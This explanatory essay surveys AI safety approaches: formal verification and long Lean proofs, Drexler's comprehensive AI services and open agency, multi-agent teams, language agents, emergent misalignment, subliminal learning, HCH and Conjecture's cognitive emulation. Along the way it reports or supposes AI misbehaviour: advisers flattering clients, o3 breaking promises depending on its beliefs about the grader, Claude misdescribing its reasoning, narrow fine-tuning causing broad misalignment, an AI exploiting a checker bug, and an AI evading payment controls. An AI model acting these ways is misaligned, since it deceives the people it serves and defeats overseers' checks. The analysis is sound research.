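Verification on this scale takes a lot of work. Big Think, introducing a video interview with Fisher, says that the HACMS methods could verify up to 100,000 lines of code at a time. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a blog post on what funders should support, rates widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a safer investment and projects of more than a million lines as high-risk. According to Ammann, the effort has historically scaled poorly with a system's size. One reason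 is that parts interact, and while 10 modules form 45 pairs, 100 modules form 4,950.

Engineers can reduce the work by verifying only the most important parts of a program. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher compares this kind of "cyber-retrofit" to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Engineers can also verify a simplified version of the program, as Amazon's cloud business did for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon's engineers modeled Cedar in the proof language Lean, proved security properties of the model, and then tested whether the production code gave the same answers.

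Those tests can miss rare disagreements between the two versions, which the proof does not rule out and an attacker would look for deliberately. If the versions disagreed on one request in a billion, a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the difference.

### When the software contains a neural network

A neural network is harder to verify than ordinary code of similar length. Many networks consist of units that output zero below some threshold and pass a signal above it. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a simple formula. But 50 units have up to 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) combinations of on and off. Verifiers can often rule out many combinations together, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of units.

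For a power grid run by a neural network, Ammann proposes training a certificate. In a simple example, let x be the difference between the grid's frequency and its target, and suppose the controller halves x at every step. We can use V(x) = x² as a certificate, because

$$V(x_{\text{next}}) = \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4}V(x)$$

V falls by three quarters at every step, so the frequency approaches its target from any starting point. As with the water tank, a condition on a single step is enough to guarantee this for all later steps. In a real grid, V might be another neural network. A checker would look for states where V doesn't fall, and training would use any it finds to improve the next attempt.

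Engineers would still need a model of how the grid responds and a precise property to prove, such as "the frequency returns to its target." Even if the verifier could handle a network the size of a language model, there is no similarly precise way to state that the model gives honest advice.

### A 17-million-line proof

Finding and checking long formal proofs used to be a major obstacle, but AI can now write very long ones. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reports that an internal Anthropic model had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, following a known human proof. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling it, so Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

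On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof, which Alpöge had found with Claude, contained about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

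*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the fastest checker processed the 61.6-gigabyte export in only 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 parallel threads. Another took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude, that was over 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked both versions and found no errors. The length of a machine-written proof may therefore be a poor guide to how long the proof needs to be.

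Checking the proof was much faster than understanding it. Rubinstein used AI models to help write a guide for human readers. Two days after the release, the guide had reached 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians could be confident that the theorem was true before they could follow the whole argument. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to trust safety proofs on the same basis.

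The checker itself then needs to be trustworthy. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to, but still built con-leche, the checker that took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. It comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

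### Why "cause no harm" is a harder target

The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state in Lean. For a complex number s, the statement is

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. Experts had already checked Mathlib's definitions of these terms, and nobody had to measure anything in the physical world.

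Even a short mathematical statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Longer statements are harder to check. When Buzzard wrote the post, a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom had proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system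 had proved the theorem, since many mistakes would have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

That reassurance is much weaker for safety specifications. A specification that leaves out a harm is easier to satisfy than a complete one, so a successful proof is not evidence that the list of harms is complete. Suppose a programmer wants software that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The programmer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, because people know exactly what sorting means.

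Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to game than ordinary software tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is an advantage when the specification is complete. A program could pass a thousand tests by memorizing the answers, but it couldn't pass a proof about every possible list that way. The first specification is incomplete, so the checker would still accept the empty list.

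Readers can also misunderstand what a proof covers. OpenAI's October 2026 release included 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that a computer had verified its main result.

A specification such as "cause no harm" would require definitions of harm, of causing it, and of how far into the future to look. People would also disagree about what it requires. Farmers might want a reservoir kept full for the summer, while people living below the dam want it kept low in case of floods. A proof can establish that the water stays below a chosen level, but people still have to agree on the level. Ammann therefore includes methods for eliciting people's preferences and bargaining over acceptable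 risks in the programme.

### Fitting the model to the world

A correct specification is only as useful as the world model that goes with it. HACMS could assume correct hardware and remote attackers because engineers understood what a vehicle's software was supposed to control. The proof would not cover an attacker with physical access. Knowing which assumptions matter is much harder in an open-ended domain.

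Ammann hopes to extend formal modelling to the climate, epidemics, ecosystems and whole economies. The plan aims to make scientific models easier to combine and audit, but does not promise certified autonomous control in these domains. According to the plan, verification may have to shift from checking whether a model is correct to checking whether it is consistent.

Two consistent models can make very different predictions. For example, two models of an epidemic might both start with 100 new cases a week, with new cases growing by 20% a week in one and 50% in the other. Both can count every person once and solve every equation correctly. After ten weeks, the first predicts about 620 new cases a week and the second about 5,800. A proof based on the first model could show that a hospital has enough beds, but if the second growth rate is the true one, the hospital will run out. Planners could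 not find the right rate by proving more theorems. They would need data on how the disease is spreading, and people may change their behaviour while the planners collect it.

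## Composing general ability from narrow modules

Modular designs restrict the job that each AI has, whereas the guaranteed safe framework restricts which plans an AI may carry out. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a large collection of AI services could together do everything people want from a general AI, although each service would perform only a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Drexler calls the collection comprehensive AI services (CAIS). One service would develop new ones, so the collection could keep taking on new kinds of tasks.

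Drexler expects deep learning to remain opaque, so each service may be a neural network whose internal workings nobody understands. He relies on people knowing what each service is for, what information it receives and what it produces. Constructability, by contrast, would also make the internal workings of most parts understandable.

### Following a bridge through the system

Drexler's main example is engineering design. Suppose a town wants a footbridge. A conversational service discusses it with the council and writes an informal description saying that cyclists will use the bridge and boats must pass under it. Another service turns this into a technical specification with a span, maximum load, clearance and budget, and consults the council if the requirements conflict.

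A generator then proposes designs, a simulator tests them, and a scoring service ranks the results. This cycle may repeat thousands of times. Other services look for problems that the specification omits, using models of what people usually approve of or object to. The council receives a few designs with their costs and risks. Separate systems help build and monitor the bridge only after the council has chosen a design.

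The generator needs information about steel but not about the council's bank account, and it gets a fixed amount of computing time. It can produce drawings but cannot order materials. Drexler points out that human engineers divide the work in much the same way. A single general agent would have to do the same subtasks, but people couldn't inspect the intermediate steps.

### Why no part should need a long-range goal

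The bridge may stand for a century, but no service has to pursue a goal for that long. The generator is scored on how its drawings perform in a simulation that may take minutes, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the score. Drexler adds that developers will optimize each service for its task, so any effort it spends on something else will count against it. On this view, stronger optimization makes a service more narrowly focused.

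This argument applies to goals that reduce performance during training. It doesn't rule out a goal that has no effect on performance until the situation changes, such as the CoinRun agent's goal of reaching the wall. The bridge generator might similarly learn to favour a type of joint that happened to suit every river in its training data. But its task is narrow, so the likely result is a bad drawing, which the simulator or an engineer could catch. Bounded tasks therefore limit the damage from a wrong learned objective more reliably than they prevent a system from learning one.

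Services that give advice need particular care, because an adviser can improve its results by manipulating the client. Let V(a) be the value of following advice a, and let A(a) be the probability that the client follows it. If rejected advice is worth nothing, developers could train the adviser to maximize either of these scores:

$$A(a)\,V(a) \qquad \text{or} \qquad V(a)$$

Suppose a good bridge design is worth 100 to the town, but has only a 50% chance of acceptance if described honestly. A worse design is worth 60, but has a 95% chance if described flatteringly. If the score is value multiplied by the chance of acceptance, the good design gets 50 and the worse one gets 57, which rewards flattery. If the score assumes the town will follow the advice, the designs get 100 and 60. Drexler recommends the second method, but concedes that companies competing for customers may reward appealing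 advice anyway.

### From narrow services to separate roles

In 2019 Drexler doubted that anyone would gain much by training a single system end to end on tasks as different as conversation, driving and AI research. Large language models have since made his view look much less plausible. One model can converse, write software and prove theorems, and companies often adapt it to a new task instead of training a specialist from scratch.

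In a later essay, Drexler adapted the idea to such models under the name "open agency". People supply a goal as a prompt, and generative models propose many different plans. Other models criticize and compare the plans, and most are rejected at this stage. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines. For a holiday, one system could suggest itineraries, another could check them against the traveller's budget, and a third could make the reservations once the traveller had chosen.

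An open agency separates roles rather than abilities, and Drexler says that large models of any ability level could fill every role. This separation still improves safety, because the planner must write down its plan for another component to carry out, and critics can reject a plan that is badly explained. But the system loses the protection that comes from using parts too limited to plan for themselves.

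### The case for integrated agents

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubts that many complex tasks can be divided cleanly among separate services. To write the critique, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it constantly and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. It is hard to see how an "understanding" service would pass such an impression to an "essay-writing" service. A system could still be modular inside, as the brain is, but Ngo expects modules whose roles people specify, or even understand, to be less competitive than modules that training arranges freely. Many tasks also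 use the same mental abilities, so it may be more efficient to put those abilities in one system that learns new tasks quickly.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents have an economic advantage over tools. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it. An agent can act without waiting, and it can also choose what to try next, which data to look at and how long to think, so it may learn better than a tool that works only on what people give it.

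Waiting for human approval can slow a job considerably. Suppose an AI takes one minute for each of 100 steps, and a person needs ten minutes to approve a step. The job takes 100 minutes without approvals and 1,100 minutes with an approval at every step. If the person approves only the plan and four milestones, it takes 150 minutes. Drexler's design allows this compromise because it includes agents for bounded tasks. Drexler also accepts direct AI control where speed is critical, as in guiding a missile. For long-term strategy, he thinks people will keep their authority, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer them excellent options.

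Ngo replies that a chief executive who cannot improve on the AI's advice has little reason to stay. A company might then combine its services into one system and give it an open-ended goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. Even without such a goal, something has to assign work to the services. An overseer that can do this for any task needs broad knowledge and the ability to follow long-term plans. If it has a goal of its own, it can use the other services to pursue it. Developers could also build the overseer from bounded services, but this again raises the question of how well such a system would compete.

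### What teams of agents gain and lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured what happens when language models divide a task. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organization, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. In centralized teams, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In decentralized teams, the agents talked to each other, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with direct conversation. Teams and single agents had the same tools and similar computing budgets.

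| Type of task | Single agent's score | Best reported change with a team | Worst reported change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
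| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative, so the best financial teams raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. Dividing the work lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all tasks and team types, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Teams of agents did well when the work could be done in parallel. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while others studied company filings and operations, and a coordinator then combined the findings. Teams did badly when each step depended on the last. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the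 third agent did anything necessary. Messages between agents used up computation they needed for reasoning.

Extra agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. If that pattern holds, teams will help less on any given task as models improve, although people may also give the models harder tasks. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, and the software and command-line results came from only 20 problems per combination.

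The result most relevant to safety is Kim and colleagues' estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold as they spread through independent teams, but only 4.4-fold in centralized teams, where the coordinator could catch them. This supports Drexler's idea of separating the people or systems that judge proposals from those that make them. However, all the agents were general language models, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of dividing the work, not those of using narrow parts.

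Larger teams of agents also take more computation to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents developed applications, each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination dominated, and token use rose both per agent and in total. Splitting a job among many small modules for safety may therefore require more computation. Some proposals would go much further and split the reasoning itself into tiny steps.

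### A goal that no module holds

A group of modules can also steer towards an outcome that none of them represents. For example, a website might use three services. A content generator writes posts similar to the previous day's successful ones. A click predictor estimates how many readers will open each post. An automatic tester shows readers the most promising posts and gives more space to those that get more clicks. Each task is narrow and ends within a day.

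Suppose 5% of the posts are angry at first, and that readers click on 6% of the angry posts they see but only 4% of the calm ones. If each type's share of the next day's posts is proportional to its clicks, the share x of angry posts changes according to

$$x_{\text{next}} = \frac{6x}{6x + 4(1-x)}$$

The ratio of angry to calm posts grows by half every day. Angry posts make up about 75% of the total after 10 days and more than 99% after 20. The generator only imitates, the predictor only estimates, and the tester only compares click counts. Yet the site has become angrier, as if someone had planned it, and if angry readers click more, the readers may become angrier too.

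The loop would also adapt to some attempts to correct it. If moderators banned insults, the tester would give more space to whichever permitted posts got the most clicks. The loop would not hide its activity or resist being switched off, as a planner with the same aim might, because no part of it predicts what the moderators will do. This behavior is closer to specification gaming than to inner misalignment, since people chose clicks as the score. But testing each module separately would not reveal the problem, because each does its job correctly.

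Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) anticipated both parts of this problem. It warns that services may please the people they harm and that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and it calls for further study of how to avoid this. Designers could break the loop by not training the generator on the winning posts, or by having someone track how the whole site is changing. Either change would probably reduce clicks, so a company that competes for them has a reason not to make it.

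### Goals in readable text

Language agents combine modular design with a large general model. Each has a language model, a program that calls it repeatedly, and files that store goals, observations and plans as ordinary sentences. In an experiment called Smallville, researchers placed such agents in a simulated town and gave them backstories. One agent, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent a day persuading the other residents to vote for him. The program recorded his observations and prompted the model to identify important memories and write his next plan.

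Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that this design largely avoids both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. A user can tell a robot to put the red block on the blue one instead of rewarding it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The user can also say whether colour or shape matters, even if the two always went together in the agent's earlier experience. Anyone can read the agent's goal in the file.

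They start from a published estimate that, if people build AGI, the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of it is about 10%. The estimate multiplies four probabilities:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

The first three probabilities are that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems seek power, and that those systems permanently disempower humanity. The last is that this would be a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents reduce the first three. With large reductions, the total falls to about 0.05%, and with modest ones to 1.9%. The calculation covers only loss of control, not misuse. Kirk-Giannini stresses this limit in a later reply to a critic, because a malicious user can also write a goal in plain English.

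The argument requires the goal written in a file to control what the agent does. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 by Højmark and colleagues are a useful test of this requirement. On the same task, the late checkpoint usually broke or usually kept its promise, depending on what training had led it to believe about its grader. Those beliefs were in the model's parameters, so nobody could have predicted the difference by reading the instructions.

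Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether the language model might have its own goals. They argue that it would have no reason to mislead, because nobody tells it that its output drives an agent. They add that its parameters stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term plan in the memory file, where people could read it.

The first reply is weaker now that developers train language models specifically to act as agents. The second applies to elaborate plans but not to steady preferences. If a purchasing agent's model slightly favours one supplier, the same parameters will produce the same bias at every purchase, even if nothing in the file mentions it. The model's written reasons may not reveal the bias, since a model can misdescribe how it reached an answer, as Claude did when it explained how it added numbers.

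Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest having an older model, such as GPT-4, grade each plan for danger and stop the agent if the plan fails the check. This could catch a plan whose text looks harmful. It would help less with the purchasing agent, since every order would look reasonable. Plain-language goals make a task easier to specify, and a written plan gives people something to check. But a reduction from 10% to 0.05% depends on the text controlling the model much more tightly than it did in the o3 experiments.

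### Are modules cut from one model narrow?

A developer can turn a general model into a medical adviser or a code reviewer by training it a little further on examples of that job. This makes its output more specialized, but the model keeps its other abilities, and the extra training can change its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the job.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code after it had already received safety training. It then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored", as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recount in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the test on four families of models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, and compared them with matching versions trained on secure code. The researchers asked eight open-ended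 questions 30 times each, and alignment scores fell after insecure training in all four families.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined models trained on narrow sets of bad medical, financial or sports advice. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its subject, eight times each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.

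Most developers would not deliberately train a module on bad advice, but Zhang and colleagues also found misalignment after training on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. The researchers also varied how fast the model learned over the course of training, and found no schedule that taught it the narrow material equally well with clearly less damage elsewhere. One possible explanation, from earlier work they cite, is that general misalignment is an easier and more stable solution for the network than misbehaving on one subject.

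Testing a module in ordinary conversation may miss misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide misalignment until a particular context brings it out. After training that included insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often when a code template or a note about Python programming was added to a question. Modules often send each other code and structured data, so one that behaves well with human testers might behave worse inside the finished system.

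Modules with the same origin may also influence each other through their training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and train a "student" on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, although the word never appeared in that training data.

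*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the filter in the original number experiments removed 23–38% of the data, and that code and written reasoning could carry traits too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that subliminal learning appears most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same model. In an open agency, the proposer and the critic might well be copies of one model, and developers might train one on the other's output after checking that it looked harmless.

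The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it in open-weight models only when they used LoRA, a cheap training method that freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them. If W₀ is a table of original parameters, LoRA uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where B and A are much smaller tables, r (the rank) sets their size, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

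In one experiment, training a Qwen model at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves raised the share of its answers naming the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%. The figure dropped to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training. The effect weakened at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on traits. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a different mechanism, in which the student picks up the shift in internal activity that the teacher's instruction causes. That study trained each student on 10,000 examples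 and tested it with 50 questions about its preferences.

Even without any such transfer, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of dangerous plans of a certain kind. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of these plans, but if they are copies that fail on the same plans, all three will miss 10%. Developers can reduce this risk by using critics from different companies, although models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

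Designers could also use parts that are narrow from the start. *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* (Ferreira, 2026) describes Jev, a model that evaluates statements and makes decisions for other software to use, rather than chatting. TypeSafe AI claims that Jev is 193 times faster and 445 times cheaper than a large language model, but neither figure measures how often its decisions are correct. A model that can only return a judgment on a statement has few ways to carry out a plan of its own. However, something has to divide a job into statements for it to judge, and for an open-ended job that will probably be a general model.

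## Emulating human reasoning

Some researchers would build AI from steps of reasoning that a person could have carried out, whatever the system's task. People are often unreliable and sometimes dangerous, but we know from long experience roughly what they can do and how they go wrong. Nobody has that experience with a newly trained network. The most abstract version of the idea is an endless tree of people who answer one another's questions. The company Conjecture tried to turn a similar idea into software, which it called Cognitive Emulation (CoEm).

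### A tree of people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, imagines a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If H is the machine and q is a question, then

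$$H(q) = \text{Hugh}(q, H)$$

Suppose Hugh has to decide whether a town can afford a new school. He might ask one copy what the building would cost and another how many children will live nearby in ten years. If everyone asks five questions and the tree has six levels below Hugh, it contains 19,531 people. At ten minutes each, they do more than 3,200 hours of work. But everyone on the same level can work at the same time, so Hugh has his answer after about 70 minutes.

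Supporters hope a large enough tree could match one person who thought about the question for years. Sceptics see no reason to expect this, because nobody in the tree ever thinks for long. *Humans Consulting HCH* calls the process the best precisely specified model of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also a pretty problematic one.

One problem is that H appears on both sides of the equation. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that many different machines might satisfy it, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh passes a question straight to the machine and repeats its answer, any answer satisfies the equation, even a false one. A tree with a bottom level avoids this, because the people there have no machine and must answer from what they know.

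HCH also assumes a machine that imitates Hugh perfectly, but in practice developers would have to train a model to take the place of the copies. That model could answer every training question as Hugh would and still have an objective of its own. Splitting up the work would limit the model's input at any one time and leave a written record of every question and answer, but neither would reveal the model's objective.

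### Relays and movie reviews

Researchers can test without any AI whether people can split up a hard question in this way, an approach called factored cognition. In one experiment, players took ten-minute turns writing code to solve a mathematical problem. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* mentions a problem about prime numbers for which the players needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. One player could write this check in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Other problems may not contain a part that is so easy to separate.

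The research organisation Ought (2020) ran a more careful test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then used subclaims and short quotes from the review to argue for the claim, whether or not it was true. Another expert added quotes to undermine the argument.

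The judges had not read the review, and each saw one step of the argument. Some judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if all its steps passed. For comparison, other judges saw the claim alone or with a few quotes.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
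|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time, so the judges learned something from the arguments. But these figures are flattering, because Ought chose how sceptical to be after seeing the data. In the longer arguments, a step passed only if almost all of its judges gave it a probability above 23%. When Ought used the median judgment and a threshold of 75% instead, accuracy fell to 55%. The judges disagreed widely, and on most steps their average probability was above 50% even when the experts knew the claim was false.

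Some mistakes came from the division of labour itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, since it mentioned, for instance, that one of them had graduated from college. But these clues were scattered through the text, and the rebuttal could contain only 200 characters of quotation. If q is the quotes, t is the whole text and S is the false claim, Ought describes such cases as

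$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

This supports Richard Ngo's objection to AI services, which is that some tasks require an overall impression that one part of a system cannot easily pass to another.

Longer arguments also have more steps at which a judge can wrongly reject a true claim. The divided arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and 42% of the true claims passed. If the steps passed independently, each had about an 81% chance of passing. At that rate, fewer than 2% of true claims with 20-step arguments would pass. Ought hoped that each step would be simpler in larger trees and judges would make fewer mistakes. It eventually wanted to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. But the experiment did not show that the longer arguments worked better than the claim with quotes, even though some of their judges saw more text.

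The results are hard to generalize in either direction. Ought's employees wrote the claims, knew what the experiment was for, and chose claims that suited short arguments. But several failures came from badly chosen claims or unclear instructions, which a better experiment could fix.

Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models and became a separate company in 2023. Process supervision, which developers can apply to a model's reasoning, still uses the broader idea of judging work one step at a time.

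### What Conjecture proposed

Conjecture published its proposal in February 2023 and named Ought and Christiano among those with similar ideas. It wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Deep Blue would not qualify, because no person plays by searching through so many moves.

A CoEm emulates a person's thought processes without simulating neurons. It can use a neural network, ordinary code or anything else, as long as the result follows the steps a person would logically take and nothing unexplained happens in the background. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which normally prevents unsafe uses of memory. Programmers who need an exception must mark it with the word "unsafe", so anyone reading the code knows where the danger is.

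Conjecture uses the term "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. This includes most machine learning and much of human intuition. Developers today usually add capabilities by adding Magic. Conjecture accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and record where they used it and why.

The developers of such a system should be able to predict its capabilities and keep them within human limits. By contrast, people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. Conjecture also expected a CoEm to be easy to switch between tasks, like a paid worker. It thought that developers could largely leave out human emotions, values and desires.

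Later that year, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described the systems as workflows that users can read and edit. Developers would train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly. As an invented example, an insurer's system might list what a policy covers, find the cause of the damage in a surveyor's report, compare the two and draft a decision. If the system wrongly rejected a claim, an employee could check the steps and find that it had misclassified a burst pipe as a flood.

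The introduction describes gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters, as a good way to learn about the world. It argues against using gradient descent to produce a complete policy for acting, because a process nobody understands would then determine the system's goals. Bengio and LeCun give similar reasons for separating the world model from the goal, but Conjecture also wanted the reasoning that connects the two to be readable.

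### Swapping a person for a CoEm

Conjecture proposed a test for whether developers had built a CoEm. If CoEms replaced the people in any scheme, the scheme should still work, without any drastic change in behaviour.

Suppose a charity requires two employees to approve every payment above £10,000. The rule works because employees can make only a limited number of payments a day, they fear prosecution, and two of them will rarely agree to steal. An AI might judge each payment as well as an employee does and still fail the test. If it wanted to move a million pounds, it could make 100 payments of £10,000 in a second, before anyone noticed. Passing the test therefore depends on whether the AI shares the limits and motives that the scheme assumes, as well as on how good each decision is.

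If cognitive emulations (CoEms) worked as intended, society could control them with existing laws and institutions. Conjecture thinks these would fail for other advanced AI because they implicitly assume human limits. It claims that we know much more about when people's behaviour is acceptable and how bad the consequences can be, not that people are inherently safe.

One reader objected that we are not good at this either, since nobody knows how to build a company whose leaders reliably behave well. Another replied that food companies do not routinely and knowingly poison their customers, and that medicine now does more good than harm, both improvements on Victorian times. Conjecture's argument requires only this modest kind of success, but that success must also carry over to machines.

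### Trusting the copy or the copying process

An older proposal is to scan a particular person's brain and simulate it on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a simulation an "em". We would trust an em because we trusted the person and the copying process, even though the simulation would be as hard to understand as any other large network. Conjecture instead wanted people to trust a CoEm because they understood the finished system.

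A small scanning error might change an em's character without anyone being able to find the fault among billions of simulated connections. In a CoEm, developers could in principle find the faulty step. But an accurate em would inherit the person's conscience along with everything else, even if no one knew how conscience works, while the developers of a CoEm would have to understand any human quality they wanted to keep.

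This makes it risky to leave out emotions and values. Conjecture wants systems to be safe for the same reasons that people are, and it acknowledges that laws also rely on emotional and cultural constraints and self-preservation instincts. In the charity, the two-person rule works partly because people fear prison. A CoEm without that fear would be easier to redirect, but developers would need to replace the fear with something else before the CoEm could pass the swap test.

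### Human-like answers and human-like causes

A system can behave like a person for reasons that are nothing like a person's. Language models learn from human writing, so they are good at producing the explanations people would give, even when those explanations are false, as when Claude misdescribed how it had added two numbers. A workflow with readable steps doesn't solve this problem if a language model carries out each step. The insurer's employee can see that the system looked for the cause of the damage, but not how the model chose "flood".

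The swap test cannot settle this, because it compares behaviour only in the situations tested, and the CoinRun agent also behaved well until the coin moved. Studying errors would be more informative. Conjecture predicts that a CoEm will fail in human-like ways when unsure. People who add long numbers by hand often forget to carry a one, so a system that adds as they do should make more mistakes when there are more carries. If its mistakes followed some other pattern, it would probably be using another method. Even a close match would be only indirect evidence, since a network could also learn to imitate human mistakes.

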